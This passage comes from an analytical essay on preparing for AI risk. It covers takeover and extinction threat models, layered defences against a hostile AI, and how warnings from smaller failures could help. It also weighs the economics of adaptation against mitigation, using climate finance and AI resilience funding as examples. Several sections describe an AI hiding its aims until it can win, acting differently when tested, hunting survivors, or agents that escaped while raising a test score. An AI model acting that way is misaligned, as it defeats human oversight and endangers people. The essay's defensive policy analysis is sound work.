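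Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, its share of major corporate decisions, and the complexity of laws. The table combines some of their measures with others that follow from the argument.

| What to watch | Human influence is falling if | Human influence is holding if |
|---|---|---|
| Government revenue | Most of it comes from AI profits, and strikes and protests no longer change policy | Governments still need people's work, or respond to them without needing it |
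| Company decisions | AI makes most large investments, and managers almost never overrule it | Managers can explain the decisions and sometimes reject AI's advice |
| Law | Legislators and judges can't interpret new laws without AI | They can explain the laws in their own words |
| Public opinion | Limits on AI that most people want keep failing | Such limits become law and companies obey them |
| Reversals | Institutions try to take decisions back from AI and can't | They take some back and keep working |

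No single measure is enough to show that people are losing control. Taxes on AI profits could grow in a healthy democracy, and laws were complicated long before AI. Returning decisions from AI to people is the most informative measure, because it directly tests the ability to adapt. A government could pick one AI-run service a year, return its decisions to people for a month, and publish how long the change took and what went wrong. If the change took longer each year, people would be losing control even if they were satisfied with the service.

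## Extinction and sudden takeover, and what adaptation could still do

A government that gradually hands too many decisions to AI may have years to notice and take some of them back. A sudden takeover, in which AI systems seize control against people's wishes, might give it only days, and extinction would leave nobody to respond. Adaptation may still help before either happens.

### Why nobody learns from extinction

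In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom sorts disasters by how many people they affect and whether those people could recover. He calls a world war fought with conventional weapons "endurable", however horrible, because humanity could eventually rebuild. An existential risk threatens everyone and is "terminal", meaning it would either wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically reduce what that life could achieve.

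People learned to deal with epidemics and car crashes by living through many of them, but Bostrom rules out trial and error for existential risks. The philosopher Toby Ord makes much the same argument in *The Precipice* (2020). Nobody would be left to learn from extinction, and people who survived a permanent takeover would be unable to act on what they had learned.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2012) quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger than the difference between peace and the first war, though most people see it the other way around. His reason was that the Earth could support people for another billion years. The comparison also matters for adaptation, even to people who value future generations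 less than Parfit did, because a war that killed 99% of today's population would leave about 80 million people who could try to prevent the next one.

Bostrom concludes that people have to anticipate existential dangers and get their precautions right the first time. He admits that few institutions can do this, and that clumsy attempts could increase the total risk, for example if governments used a speculative threat to justify military aggression or an oppressive security service.

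### The first try that counts

Eliezer Yudkowsky has long applied this argument to AI. His *AGI Ruin* (2022) states that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development into two periods, "Before" and "After". In the first, AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals. In the second, a superintelligence must never try to kill everyone, because it would succeed. Researchers can run many experiments in the first period, but their methods have to work in the second, where nobody has been able to test them.

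A discussion of the LessWrong post *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reproduces the book's online explanation of this gap. The explanation uses the example of testing whether a co-worker called Bob would make a safe dictator by first making him the pretend dictator of a town. Bob might behave well because the townspeople could still beat him up and take the job away, so his behavior would be weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

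Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability, or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, gives the example of the Viking 1 Mars lander. Its engineers knew they could never visit it to fix it, so they built it to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its battery, but the update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. They never regained contact, so they could not send another update to correct the mistake.

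Engineers lost contact with a second probe, Mars Observer, in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Investigators thought the most likely cause was that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked into its pipes during 11 months of weightlessness and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers had learned a great deal from earlier probes, but that didn't prevent this failure.

Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, links the first critical try to the moment, if there is one, when AI systems first gain a decisive strategic advantage over humanity. Getting past that moment might not be enough because, as a commenter on Yudkowsky's post points out, later systems would bring further critical tries. If each of 50 successive systems had an independent 1% chance of causing extinction, the chance of surviving all 50 would be about 60%.

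The argument is strong against waiting for a disaster and then reacting, but it doesn't favour mitigation over adaptation. Adaptation can also happen in advance, and both alignment and a treaty banning superintelligence would have to work the first time.

### Lowering the chance of a loss or its size

In 1972 the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished two ways to reduce a risk. "Self-protection" makes a loss less likely, and "self-insurance" makes it smaller. For a shopkeeper facing burglary, fitting a better lock is self-protection, and keeping less cash in the till is self-insurance. *National Adversity* (Ihori and McGuire, 2008) applies the distinction to whole countries.

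For ordinary losses, mitigation and adaptation can be equally useful. A 2% chance of losing $100,000 is an average loss of $2,000, and halving either the chance or the amount reduces it to $1,000. But Cook and Graham noticed that insurance theory covered only things that money can replace. Insurance can replace stolen cash, but not the only photograph of somebody's grandmother. After extinction there would be nobody to compensate, so a remedy that starts then would be worth nothing.

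Defences that already exist can still make extinction less likely. Suppose there is a 2% chance that AI will kill everyone, divided equally among four paths, such as an engineered disease or an attack on the food supply. If defences block one path, the risk falls to 1.5%. With about 8 billion people alive, that means 40 million fewer expected deaths. Alignment research that lowered the risk by the same amount would be just as valuable.

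This assumes that an AI blocked on one path gives up. If s is the chance that it succeeds by another path instead, the risk is

2% × (1 − 0.25(1 − s))

At s = 0.5 the risk is 1.75%, and at s = 0.9 it is 1.95%. If the AI can always find another way, blocking a quarter of the paths does not reduce the risk at all. Counting blocked paths therefore understates the value of defences that work against many kinds of attack or expose an attempt early.

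The same measure can reduce the size of one loss and the chance of another. A remote shelter doesn't make a pandemic less likely, but it could reduce the number of deaths. If the people inside were the only survivors and could rebuild, it would also have prevented extinction.

### Three chances to stop a disaster

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience stops a global catastrophe from killing everyone or preventing recovery. Their "resilience" is narrower than the usual meaning, since it covers only the last stage. The chance of extinction from a particular risk is

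p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that prevention fails, g is the chance that response then fails, and e is the chance that resilience fails after that. The figures below are invented.

| Risk | Prevention fails (c) | Response fails (g) | Resilience fails (e) | Extinction (p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe pandemic | 20% | 30% | 0.1% | 0.006% |
| Large asteroid | 0.001% | Nearly 100% | 10% | 0.0001% |
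| Hostile AI with a modest advantage | 10% | 50% | 40% | 2% |
| Hostile AI that is far superior | 10% | 95% | 95% | 9% |

Halving any of the three probabilities halves the chance of extinction. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend asking which layer's probability of failure a given budget could halve the most times. The first improvements to a layer are usually the cheapest, so a large enough budget should normally be split among all three.

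An asteroid strike is an exception because its effects are global almost at once. They would spend little on response and put the money into deflecting asteroids and securing food production for survivors.

The last row of the table shows a similar problem. Doubling the chance that response works, from 5% to 10%, lowers the risk of extinction only from 9% to about 8.6%, while halving the chance that prevention fails lowers it to 4.5%. So the case for putting mitigation first is very strong if hostile AI would be far superior. Against an AI with only a modest advantage, halving the failure rate of response or resilience may be as practical as halving that of prevention.

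### Whether the later defences would fail against AI

Unlike an asteroid, a hostile AI might hunt for survivors. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call this "agency risk", because a deliberate attacker can anticipate people's survival plans and respond to them. One of their examples is an AI that improves unexpectedly fast and kills humans to stop them from interfering with its goals. A shelter could protect people from a disease as long as nobody brings it inside, but an AI could look for the shelter.

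The three layers could also fail together. Suppose a catastrophe has begun, and the AI behind it is equally likely to be weak or far superior. Response and resilience each fail 10% of the time against the weak AI and 95% of the time against the superior one. Both fail 1% of the time against the weak AI and 90% of the time against the superior one, so the chance of extinction is about 46%. Multiplying the two layers' average failure rates, 52.5% each, would give only 28%. That is too low because an AI that has already defeated the response is probably the superior one, so resilience is likely to fail too.

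The later defences might not be hopeless. AI systems currently need people to generate electricity, make chips and repair machines. An AI that killed everyone before robots could do this work would probably soon stop running. That gives an AI a reason to keep people alive for a while, though not to leave them in charge. Other AI systems might also help people, as Buterin hopes, if they weren't allied with the attacker.

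A takeover could be a one-shot problem for the AI too. If the attempt failed, people might shut the system down and guard more carefully against the next one. One reader of Yudkowsky's post raised this possibility, but another doubted that a failed takeover would lead to any lasting prevention.

Gruetzemacher (2026) notes that very little work addresses what to do once an AI system is operating outside human control, and proposes a framework for containing the system and preparing infrastructure and institutions. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, recommend developing emergency protocols. In a 2025 paper for the think tank RAND, Vermeer assessed emergency technical options against a rogue AI and found that each had significant limitations and risks.

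Some preparation is simple. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise against storing the plan for a power cut on a computer, and an emergency plan for rogue AI should likewise work without the networks that the AI might control. Officials could keep paper copies, practise reaching each other by other means and decide in advance who can order a data centre to shut down. These steps would do little against a vastly superior AI that had prepared for them, but they might be enough against a weaker one and would also help in an ordinary cyberattack.

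### How climate change compares at its worst

Climate damage usually comes in stages and leaves survivors who can respond. Reaching a hard limit to adaptation can be disastrous for a place or a way of life without threatening humanity as a whole.

In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) warn that researchers have paid dangerously little attention to the worst possibilities, including human extinction. They define "extreme" climate change as warming of at least 3°C by 2100, and note that there are few quantitative estimates of the worldwide damage at that level. They argue that governments need to know about the worst cases even if they are improbable, but they don't show that extinction is likely.

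The most worrying routes involve several failures at once. Kemp and colleagues cite an estimate that the chance of the four main maize-producing regions all losing more than 10% of their production in the same year rises from 7% at 2°C of warming to 86% at 4°C. A food shortage could then worsen a war or a financial crisis in countries that might otherwise have helped each other.

Climate change could also make another disaster harder to survive. Kemp and colleagues give the example of a nuclear war, after which survivors would have to rebuild in a damaged climate. In the three-layer formula, warming would raise e for the war even if it never threatened extinction by itself. Adaptation that protects food and water would lower e.

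Warming might not always be gradual. Kemp and colleagues cite simulations in which a type of low cloud suddenly disappears at very high levels of carbon dioxide, adding about 8°C of warming. They describe such effects as largely speculative. Reflecting sunlight could offset some warming, but temperatures would jump if the reflection stopped. It might therefore improve the typical outcome but make the worst outcome worse, as a levee can when it encourages people to build behind it.

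Even an abrupt change in climate wouldn't react to people's defences, as a hostile AI would. A grain store protected from the weather stays useful, but an AI might find and destroy it. The climate record therefore supports building resilience for survivors, but it is weak evidence that the same resilience would work against a deliberate attacker.

### Alive but unable to change course

Bostrom's later paper includes permanent losses other than extinction, such as futures in which humanity survives but never recovers from a collapse, or becomes technologically advanced in a hopelessly flawed way. An AI takeover that left people alive could belong to the second group. That would depend partly on values, since some people might accept a comfortable life under AI rule that others would find intolerable.

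A takeover like this could happen in a day, unlike the slow route to disempowerment, but the result could be similar. Survivors could understand exactly what had gone wrong and still be unable to correct it, because no institutions would be able to act on what they had learned.

Remedies would still have some value after a takeover that left people alive, because those people could be treated better or worse and might regain their freedom. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania lost their independence to the Soviet Union in 1940 and got it back in 1991, after Soviet power had weakened. But a worldwide AI regime might not weaken with age, and there would be no outside country to support its opponents. Bostrom suggests that pervasive surveillance could make even a human regime impossible to overthrow.

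Nobody living under such a regime could be sure it was permanent, so there is reason to preserve any means of recovering control, including manual equipment, private ways to communicate and people who know how to run essential services. These would be far easier to build before a takeover, and would help only if the AI couldn't find and remove them. Preventing a takeover is therefore nearly as important as preventing extinction, though preparing for life afterwards has a little value.

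### Whether a takeover is plausible

Kapoor and Narayanan expect testing to keep dangerous systems from gaining much power. *A non-review*, by an alignment researcher, accepts that AI will eventually far surpass people in areas such as hacking and biology. But he expects these abilities to arrive at different times, and points out that a takeover also requires a system to pursue its own aims in secret.

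This is a reason to doubt any account in which one system suddenly gains everything it needs to take over. It doesn't rule out a later takeover. The same researcher agrees that if deeply integrated AI models all turned malicious at once, they could cause damage "quite possibly up to an extinction level event". He hopes that people will have strong ways to measure and monitor the danger by then.

Tests could show whether the later defences might work. Evaluators could give an AI system realistic attack tools in an isolated copy of a network and have a well-equipped security team defend it with other AI systems. They could also measure how long data centres and power stations could run without human labour. A takeover would look much harder if defenders usually won and machines broke down within weeks, and more plausible if defenders kept losing and robots could maintain the whole supply chain.

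Neither test would settle whether an AI wanted to take over. A government or a small group could also use an obedient AI to take over, so evidence that AI systems follow orders would rule out only part of the danger.

### Whether smaller failures would come first

The alignment researcher's main objection to Yudkowsky and Soares is that people would see larger and larger failures before one that killed everyone. In his version of the Bob example, Bob starts with small tasks, then manages other Bobs, then runs a real town and later a province. If Bob were dangerous, he would need to hide it perfectly at every stage while still making mistakes at other tasks. The researcher thinks humanity is more likely to have had "many shots and missed them all" than to have had only one.

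A comment on Yudkowsky's post quotes Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, who expects to learn a lot from experiments and trial and error, and Sam Marks, who suggests that AI systems may start to deceive people before they are good at it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* says loss of control is more likely to emerge gradually than instantly, and recommends monitoring for early signs.

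Yudkowsky agrees that people can learn from weaker systems but says they may not learn enough, just as engineers didn't learn enough from earlier probes to save Mars Observer. A system that wanted to take over would have good reason to behave well until it could win. It might act early if it expected a newer model to replace it, which would give people a warning. But people would then be learning mostly from systems that acted too soon or clumsily, and these might not include the most dangerous ones.

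OpenAI's escaped agents show that some misbehaviour becomes visible while the damage is still small. They are weaker evidence about an AI that hides its aims, because they were trying to raise a test score, not to take over. People can also learn the wrong lesson from an incident, for example by training a model to stop one kind of visible misbehaviour without changing what caused it.

A warning reduces the risk only if it comes in time and people use it well. If w is the chance of a clear warning and u is the chance that people then prevent the disaster, the remaining risk is

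p × (1 − w × u)

If the original risk is 2%, the chance of a warning is 80%, and the chance that people use it well is 50%, the remaining risk is 1.2%. If earlier defences also block a quarter of that remaining risk, it falls to 0.9%. If people never use warnings well, even a guaranteed warning doesn't reduce the risk.

Developers could test how well lessons carry over by correcting their safety methods after an incident, applying them unchanged to the next, more capable model, and having outside evaluators look for failures. If the methods kept working over several generations, including after a large jump in ability, the case for learning step by step would be much stronger. If each generation circumvented them in a new way, or behaved well only when it detected that it was being tested, Yudkowsky and Soares would have the better argument.

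Governments can prepare to act on warnings even before they know who is right. They could agree in advance which incidents would require pausing a model's deployment, who would investigate, and what evidence would be needed to resume it. If they had to negotiate these rules during an emergency, they might run out of time to act even if they had been warned.

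## Who supplies and who pays for local adaptation and global mitigation

Writing rules for an AI emergency costs little, but most other preparations are expensive, and the people who pay for them are often not the ones who benefit. A country shares the benefit of its emission cuts with the world but keeps nearly all the benefit of a sea wall. This difference has shaped climate negotiations for decades. It is less clear for AI, because some ways of adapting to AI also help the whole world.

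### Ten countries with one choice each

Suppose ten equal countries can each spend 3 on one unit of either mitigation or adaptation. A unit of mitigation gives every country, including the buyer, a benefit of 1, for a total of 10. A unit of adaptation gives the buyer a benefit of 5 and the others nothing. Mitigation therefore does twice as much good in total, but after the cost of 3, the buyer loses 2 by mitigating and gains 2 by adapting.

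| Countries that mitigate | Net gain of each mitigating country | Net gain of each adapting country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 2 |
| 1 | −2 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 7 |
| 9 | 6 | 11 |
| 10 | 7 | – |

The ten countries do best as a group if they all mitigate. But each one gains 4 by switching to adaptation, whatever the others do. If each follows its own interest, they all adapt and end up with 2 each instead of 7.

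Giving the countries more money would not solve this. A country with 6 to spend would buy the adaptation and still refuse to pay 3 for mitigation that returned only 1. So in this example the option of adapting does not stop countries from mitigating, which is consistent with there being only weak evidence that talk of adaptation reduces support for emission cuts.

A treaty could help, but countries would be tempted to stay out of it. If six countries agreed to mitigate, each would gain 3, compared with 2 if everyone adapted, but the four countries outside the treaty would gain 8 each.

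Real countries also differ in size. A country that received 4 of the 10 units of benefit would find mitigation worth its cost even if it acted alone. Large economies therefore have more reason to cut emissions than small ones, though they would still cut less than is best for the world as a whole.

### What students chose

Hasson, Löfgren and Visser (2009), in *Climate Change in a Public Goods Game*, tested a similar choice on students at the University of Cape Town. They put the students in groups of four and asked them to imagine they were national policymakers. Each student had 100 rand at stake and a separate budget, which they had to spend entirely on mitigation or entirely on adaptation.

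If nobody in the group mitigated, a disaster was certain. Each person who mitigated cut its probability by 17.5 percentage points, so a 30% risk remained even if all four did. In the milder version of the game, a student who had adapted kept 58 rand after a disaster, and one who had mitigated kept 20. Students would earn an average of 76 rand each if all four mitigated and 58 if all four adapted, but a student who adapted while the other three mitigated would average 80.

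Only 26.5% chose to mitigate, which is more than pure self-interest predicts but less than the 40–60% who usually cooperate in such games. A more severe disaster made no significant difference, with 28% mitigating in the milder version and 25% in the harsher one.

Expectations about other people seemed to matter more. Students who thought that most of their group had mitigated were more likely to have done so themselves. About 60% said they would mitigate if the other three all did. Hasson and colleagues conclude that countries need to trust each other's promises.

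The students' answers about what they would do are less reliable than their actual choices, because no money depended on the answers. In the milder version, 47% said they would mitigate even if nobody else did, although only 28% had just chosen to mitigate. The experiment was also small, with results for 64 participants, although the paper mentions 144. Unlike the students, governments can split their budgets, meet every year and punish each other through trade.

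### Paying for other countries' sea walls

In the ten-country example, each country pays for its own adaptation because it can afford to. Many real countries cannot, and a rich country that pays for a sea wall in Bangladesh gets little protection from it. Funding adaptation in poor countries is therefore a problem much like funding mitigation.

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates the shortfall in adaptation finance every year, and Global Issues' *‘The world is not ready’* (2026) reports the latest figures. Developing countries will need about $305 billion a year by 2035, roughly ten times the $28.2–31.7 billion that international public finance provided for adaptation in 2024. The 2024 total was about $1 billion more than the year before. The estimated need could double if it included what private companies must spend to protect themselves.

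Private investors have not filled the gap. According to Carbon News, UNEP estimated in its 2025 report that private investment in public adaptation priorities was around $5 billion a year and could realistically reach $50 billion with government help. An early warning system for cyclones, unlike a toll road, has no customers whose payments could repay a lender.

At COP30, the UN climate summit in Brazil in November 2025, the poorest countries asked rich ones to triple their adaptation finance by 2030, to at least $120 billion a year. The summit's weaker decision, quoted in Política por Inteiro's *Where did COP 30 leave us on adaptation finance?* (2026), "calls for efforts to at least triple adaptation finance by 2035". It doesn't give a starting year, so the target is uncertain. It could be about $85 billion, which is three times the lowest estimate for 2024, or $120 billion, which is three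 times the $40 billion that rich countries had promised to reach by 2025. UNEP uses the same range and calculates that, after inflation, it would cover only 20–29% of the need.

The money would also come out of the $300 billion a year that governments set in 2024 as a goal for all climate finance. At $120 billion, adaptation's share would rise to 40%, from 28% in 2022. Unless the total exceeds $300 billion, that increase would leave less for mitigation. Política por Inteiro points out that this shift would still cost donors more, because adaptation usually needs grants, while a solar farm can often repay a loan.

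COP31, held in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, did not settle the target. Mutsila (2026) reported in *SA's triple adaptation fails to make COP31 agenda* that African countries failed to get the tripling onto the agenda. Negotiators later kept the pledge in a draft of the summit's main text but removed the $120 billion figure, according to Eco-Business' *COP31 draft retains adaptation finance pledge*.

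The EU, Britain and several climate-vulnerable countries then rejected the main text in the final hours, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). The EU's main complaint was about fossil fuels, so a dispute over mitigation blocked a text that also dealt with adaptation. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU and write that many developing countries would have accepted the text despite its weakness on finance. They wrote for an advocacy group that sides with developing countries, but Carbon Brief also reports that many of these countries criticised the lack of progress on finance.

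Governments did agree on some smaller matters. Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* lists new arrangements for the UN's Adaptation Fund, more work on ways to measure adaptation, and rules for climate finance talks that will run through 2027–2028, none of which commits anyone to pay more.

### Sums, weakest links and best shots

Emission cuts add up, so if one country breaks its promise, the cuts that others have made still reduce warming. In a 1983 paper, the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that many public goods work differently. He imagined a low, round island where each family builds the stretch of dike in front of its own land. The sea comes in at the lowest stretch, so the family that builds the least determines how well everyone is protected. He called this a "weakest-link" good. A "best-shot" good depends only on the largest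 contribution, as when several batteries fire at one incoming missile and a single hit is enough.

If x₁ to xₙ are the contributions, the three levels of supply are

summation: x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ

weakest link: the smallest x

best shot: the largest x

Suppose four countries contribute 9, 8, 8 and 1. The sum is 26, the weakest link is 1 and the best shot is 9. If the last country raises its contribution to 5, the sum rises to 30 and the weakest link rises to 5, but the best shot stays at 9.

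The economist Scott Barrett applied this distinction to international cooperation in his 2007 book *Why Cooperate?*. One capable country could deflect an asteroid for everybody, but smallpox was a weakest-link problem because the virus could return from any country where it still spread. That gave rich countries a selfish reason to help pay for vaccination in poor ones. After the last natural case, in Somalia in 1977, every country could stop vaccinating.

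Several of the responses to AI are weakest-link or best-shot goods.

| Measure | How contributions combine | Who has reason to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting emissions | They add up | Everyone a little, so most hope that others will |
| Withholding the weights of a dangerous model | Weakest link | Careful developers, who need the least careful one to cooperate |
| Screening DNA orders | Close to weakest link, if attackers can find a company that does not screen | Every country, wherever the company is |
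| Writing a patch or designing a vaccine | Best shot | Whoever gains most from it |
| Installing the patch | Mostly local | The owner of the computer |
| Building a sea wall | Local | The town behind it |

Withholding a dangerous model is the form of AI mitigation least like cutting emissions, because the adaptation buffer ends with the first release or theft. If five developers withhold their models for two years and a sixth does so for only two months, the world gets two months to adapt. The other five lose some business with almost no benefit to anyone.

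The smallpox precedent suggests that careful developers, or their governments, should try to win over the sixth developer. But Somalia also wanted to be rid of smallpox, whereas a developer that publishes its models to attract users and challenge richer rivals may not want to wait. The others would have to offer it something worth more than the attention it gets from publishing, or threaten it with a penalty.

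By contrast, only one country needs to write a software patch. Suppose that writing it costs 3 and that each of the ten countries gains 1 from it, after paying to install it. No country would write the patch for its own benefit alone, just as none would buy the unit of mitigation. But the countries would have to share the cost of writing only one patch, because a second would add nothing. If one country gained 4, it would write the patch for itself, and the other nine could use it.

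This is roughly how commercial software works. Microsoft repairs Windows for the whole world because its customers would otherwise leave. Free software often has no such owner, which is partly why a few overloaded volunteers maintain code that large companies rely on.

A hospital that patches its own computers gets most of the benefit, as does a town that builds a sea wall. Patching also protects other people, since criminals often use one hijacked computer to attack another. Vaccination similarly protects others, because a vaccinated person is less likely to infect them.

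Adaptation to AI is therefore less local than building a sea wall. Towns and hospitals have good reason to do the local part, if they can afford it. Someone has to pay for the shared part on the world's behalf, and nothing guarantees that anyone will. But a single generous country or company could supply much of it, which no single country could do for emission cuts.

### Whether a few developers are easier to coordinate

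Advocates of AI mitigation often point out that only a handful of companies can build a frontier model, whereas almost 200 countries negotiate over the climate. According to earlier research cited in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, computing power is unusually easy to govern because outsiders can detect it, count it and deny it to those who break the rules. The world's hundreds of millions of gas boilers are much harder to track.

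The number of parties needed for mitigation differs less between climate change and advanced AI than it seems. China, the United States, India and the EU produce more than half of the world's greenhouse gases, so a deal among the four could cover most emissions, but they have not reached one that is strong enough. Having few parties makes negotiation quicker, but each still has a reason to cheat, and an arms race can happen between just two countries.

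Agreements to restrain AI also depend more on having few parties than climate agreements do, because restraint is a weakest-link good, meaning that the least restrained party determines how much protection everyone gets. If each party independently has a 90% chance of keeping its promise, the chance that all of them do is 81% with two parties and about 35% with ten.

| Number of equal parties | Average share of promised emission cuts delivered | Chance that no developer releases a dangerous model |
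|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 81% |
| 5 | 90% | 59% |
| 20 | 90% | 12% |

An agreement among 20 countries would still deliver most of the world's emission cuts, but an agreement among 20 AI developers will probably fail. This kind of mitigation therefore works only if there are few frontier developers, so their small number is more a requirement than an advantage over climate policy. That requirement becomes harder to meet as a capability gets cheaper to copy.

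In August 2026, OpenAI said it was slowing its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). This shows that a company will sometimes slow down alone, contrary to the magazine Resources, which argues that no company has an incentive to without federal rules. But OpenAI could not make other companies wait, and in the same month Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which gave everyone hacking abilities close to those that Anthropic had been withholding.

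An AI developer also gains more by breaking a pause than a country gains by leaving a climate treaty, because the developer can overtake its rivals while the country only saves some money.

A country's emissions do most of their damage elsewhere, but a developer that lost control of a superintelligence would probably be among its victims. The developer would therefore gain more from restraint than it gave up, and if it were convinced of the danger, it would hold back without a treaty. Part of the difficulty in preventing AI takeover is that developers disagree about the risk, so better evidence could help as much as a penalty. This does not apply to misuse, because the victims of a scam or a cyberattack are mostly people other than the developer.

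Having few developers thus helps more with what Toner calls frontier targets than with keeping an existing capability scarce. It also does little to control how people use AI. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* notes that companies can turn a finished model into an agent without a large training run, so decisions about agents are spread across many firms.

### OpenAI's billion and its foundation's 25 billion

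The largest sums for AI resilience so far come from OpenAI and the foundation that controls it. On 3 September 2026 the company committed $1 billion to a programme for organisations that protect essential services. The Straits Times reports that the programme will start with US water utilities, grid operators, state and local governments, community banks and nonprofits, and expand to partner countries later. OpenAI announced the programme on the same day as Astra, its most capable model at the time.

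The $1 billion consists of subsidised access to OpenAI's own security tools, along with training and technical support, rather than a cash grant. Its value depends on the price OpenAI sets for the access, which may be well above the cost of providing it. The subsidy also brings in customers who may later have to pay full price.

Even at face value, the money would provide only about $20,000 for each of the roughly 50,000 community water systems in the United States. That is useful but much less than the salary of one security specialist. The programme's order of priority is also familiar from climate policy. A company under American political pressure protects American services first, and a water utility in Kenya has to wait or pay.

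Reports disagree about how much of the OpenAI Foundation's larger pledge is for resilience. Woollaston (2026) writes in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* that the foundation has committed $25 billion to societal resilience. By the foundation's own account, in a footnote to *Resilience in the age of AI*, an essay by OpenAI co-founder Zaremba, the $25 billion covers both AI resilience and "Life Sciences & Curing Disease". OpenAI describes the commitment the same way. Neither gives a split or a timetable beyond "the years ahead", so outsiders can't tell how much will go to resilience.

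The definite sums are much smaller. Zaremba says the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants, about half of one per cent of the pledge. It also expected to spend at least $1 billion within a year across all its programmes. That would be a rapid expansion, since The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year* reports that OpenAI's nonprofit gave out $7.6 million in 2024.

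Some of the resilience money will pay for mitigation rather than adaptation. One of the programme's four areas is "AI model safety", which means making AI systems truthful, reliable and aligned with what people intend. This counts as mitigation by the "holding fixed" test. The other three areas are biological defence, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people.

Some of the foundation's choices make economic sense. Zaremba wants to concentrate on defenders who cannot afford AI-ready security and on biological defences that work against any pathogen. Large companies will pay for their own protection, so a donor achieves more by protecting weak links and funding shared tools.

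But the foundation's wealth is mostly a stake in OpenAI. It will have the most to give if OpenAI grows quickly, and much less if regulators hold the company back or investors lose interest. Its grants can still be useful, but this dependence is a reason not to let the foundation alone decide whether society needs more resilience or slower development.

### Whether resilience makes the public pay

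Suppose a developer releases a model that is good at hacking, and thousands of water utilities have to buy better security. The developer keeps the revenue from the model, while the utilities' customers pay for the protection. Critics of resilience see this as its main flaw. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* describes the objection that talk of resilience makes the technology seem inevitable and shifts responsibility to the people who have to adjust to it.

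It is unfair when a developer does not pay for the harm it causes, and the developer also has less reason to prevent that harm. It may release a model that earns it $50 million and costs everyone else $200 million, because only the $50 million appears in its accounts.

The people who carry out adaptation do not have to be the ones who pay for it. Only a utility can secure its own pumps, but a government can make AI developers cover the cost. Climate policy already makes this distinction. Bangladesh builds its own cyclone shelters, while rich countries have accepted a duty by treaty to help vulnerable countries pay for adaptation, though they have met it badly. No treaty creates a comparable duty for AI.

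Companies can also do some of the work of adaptation themselves. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* measures what a company does for other people's resilience, for example whether it gives customers tools to detect a failing AI agent and recover quickly. Its indicators apply to companies that sell or use agents as well as those that train models. Outsiders can use these indicators to hold a company to a standard of resilience, but the first trial relied on Microsoft's public documents, and a company can make a safeguard sound more effective than it is.

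AI developers should not necessarily pay the full cost of adaptation. A hospital needs protection from hackers with or without AI. If it would have spent 10 on security anyway and now has to spend 14, the developers' fair share is at most 4. Clean air in schools would also prevent ordinary flu, so taxpayers have reason to fund much of it. The extra cost is hard to measure because nobody can observe what the hospital would have needed without AI.

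Resources magazine suggests raising the money through a "token tax" on the units of text that AI models process, or through higher taxes on capital gains. The government would put some of the revenue into a permanent fund, as Alaska and Norway do with oil money. According to the magazine, Anthropic and OpenAI have both called for such a fund. The proposal is mainly meant to share AI's profits and help displaced workers, but a government could spend part of the returns on defences.

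| Way of paying | Who pays first | Does it reward careful developers? | Does it cover a free model from abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General taxes | The public | No | Yes |
| Token tax | AI companies, which may raise their prices | Only if the rate depends on risk | Not when people run it on their own computers |
| Liability | The developer responsible | Yes, for damage it can afford to pay | Only if a court can reach the developer |
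| Voluntary programmes | The company or foundation | No | Yes, for as long as the donor chooses |

A token tax would raise steady revenue. A rate of 1% on an industry with sales of $100 billion would bring in $1 billion a year, as much as OpenAI's whole cyberdefence programme. But it would charge a careful company as much as a reckless one of the same size. Liability gives developers a better incentive to be careful, but it pays out only after the harm, which is too late to build biological defences. A government that wanted both the revenue and the incentive would probably need both policies.

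Neither would raise much from a company that publishes a dangerous model abroad and charges nothing for it. A government has to protect its hospitals even when it can't make the developer pay, so taxpayers would have to cover that cost.
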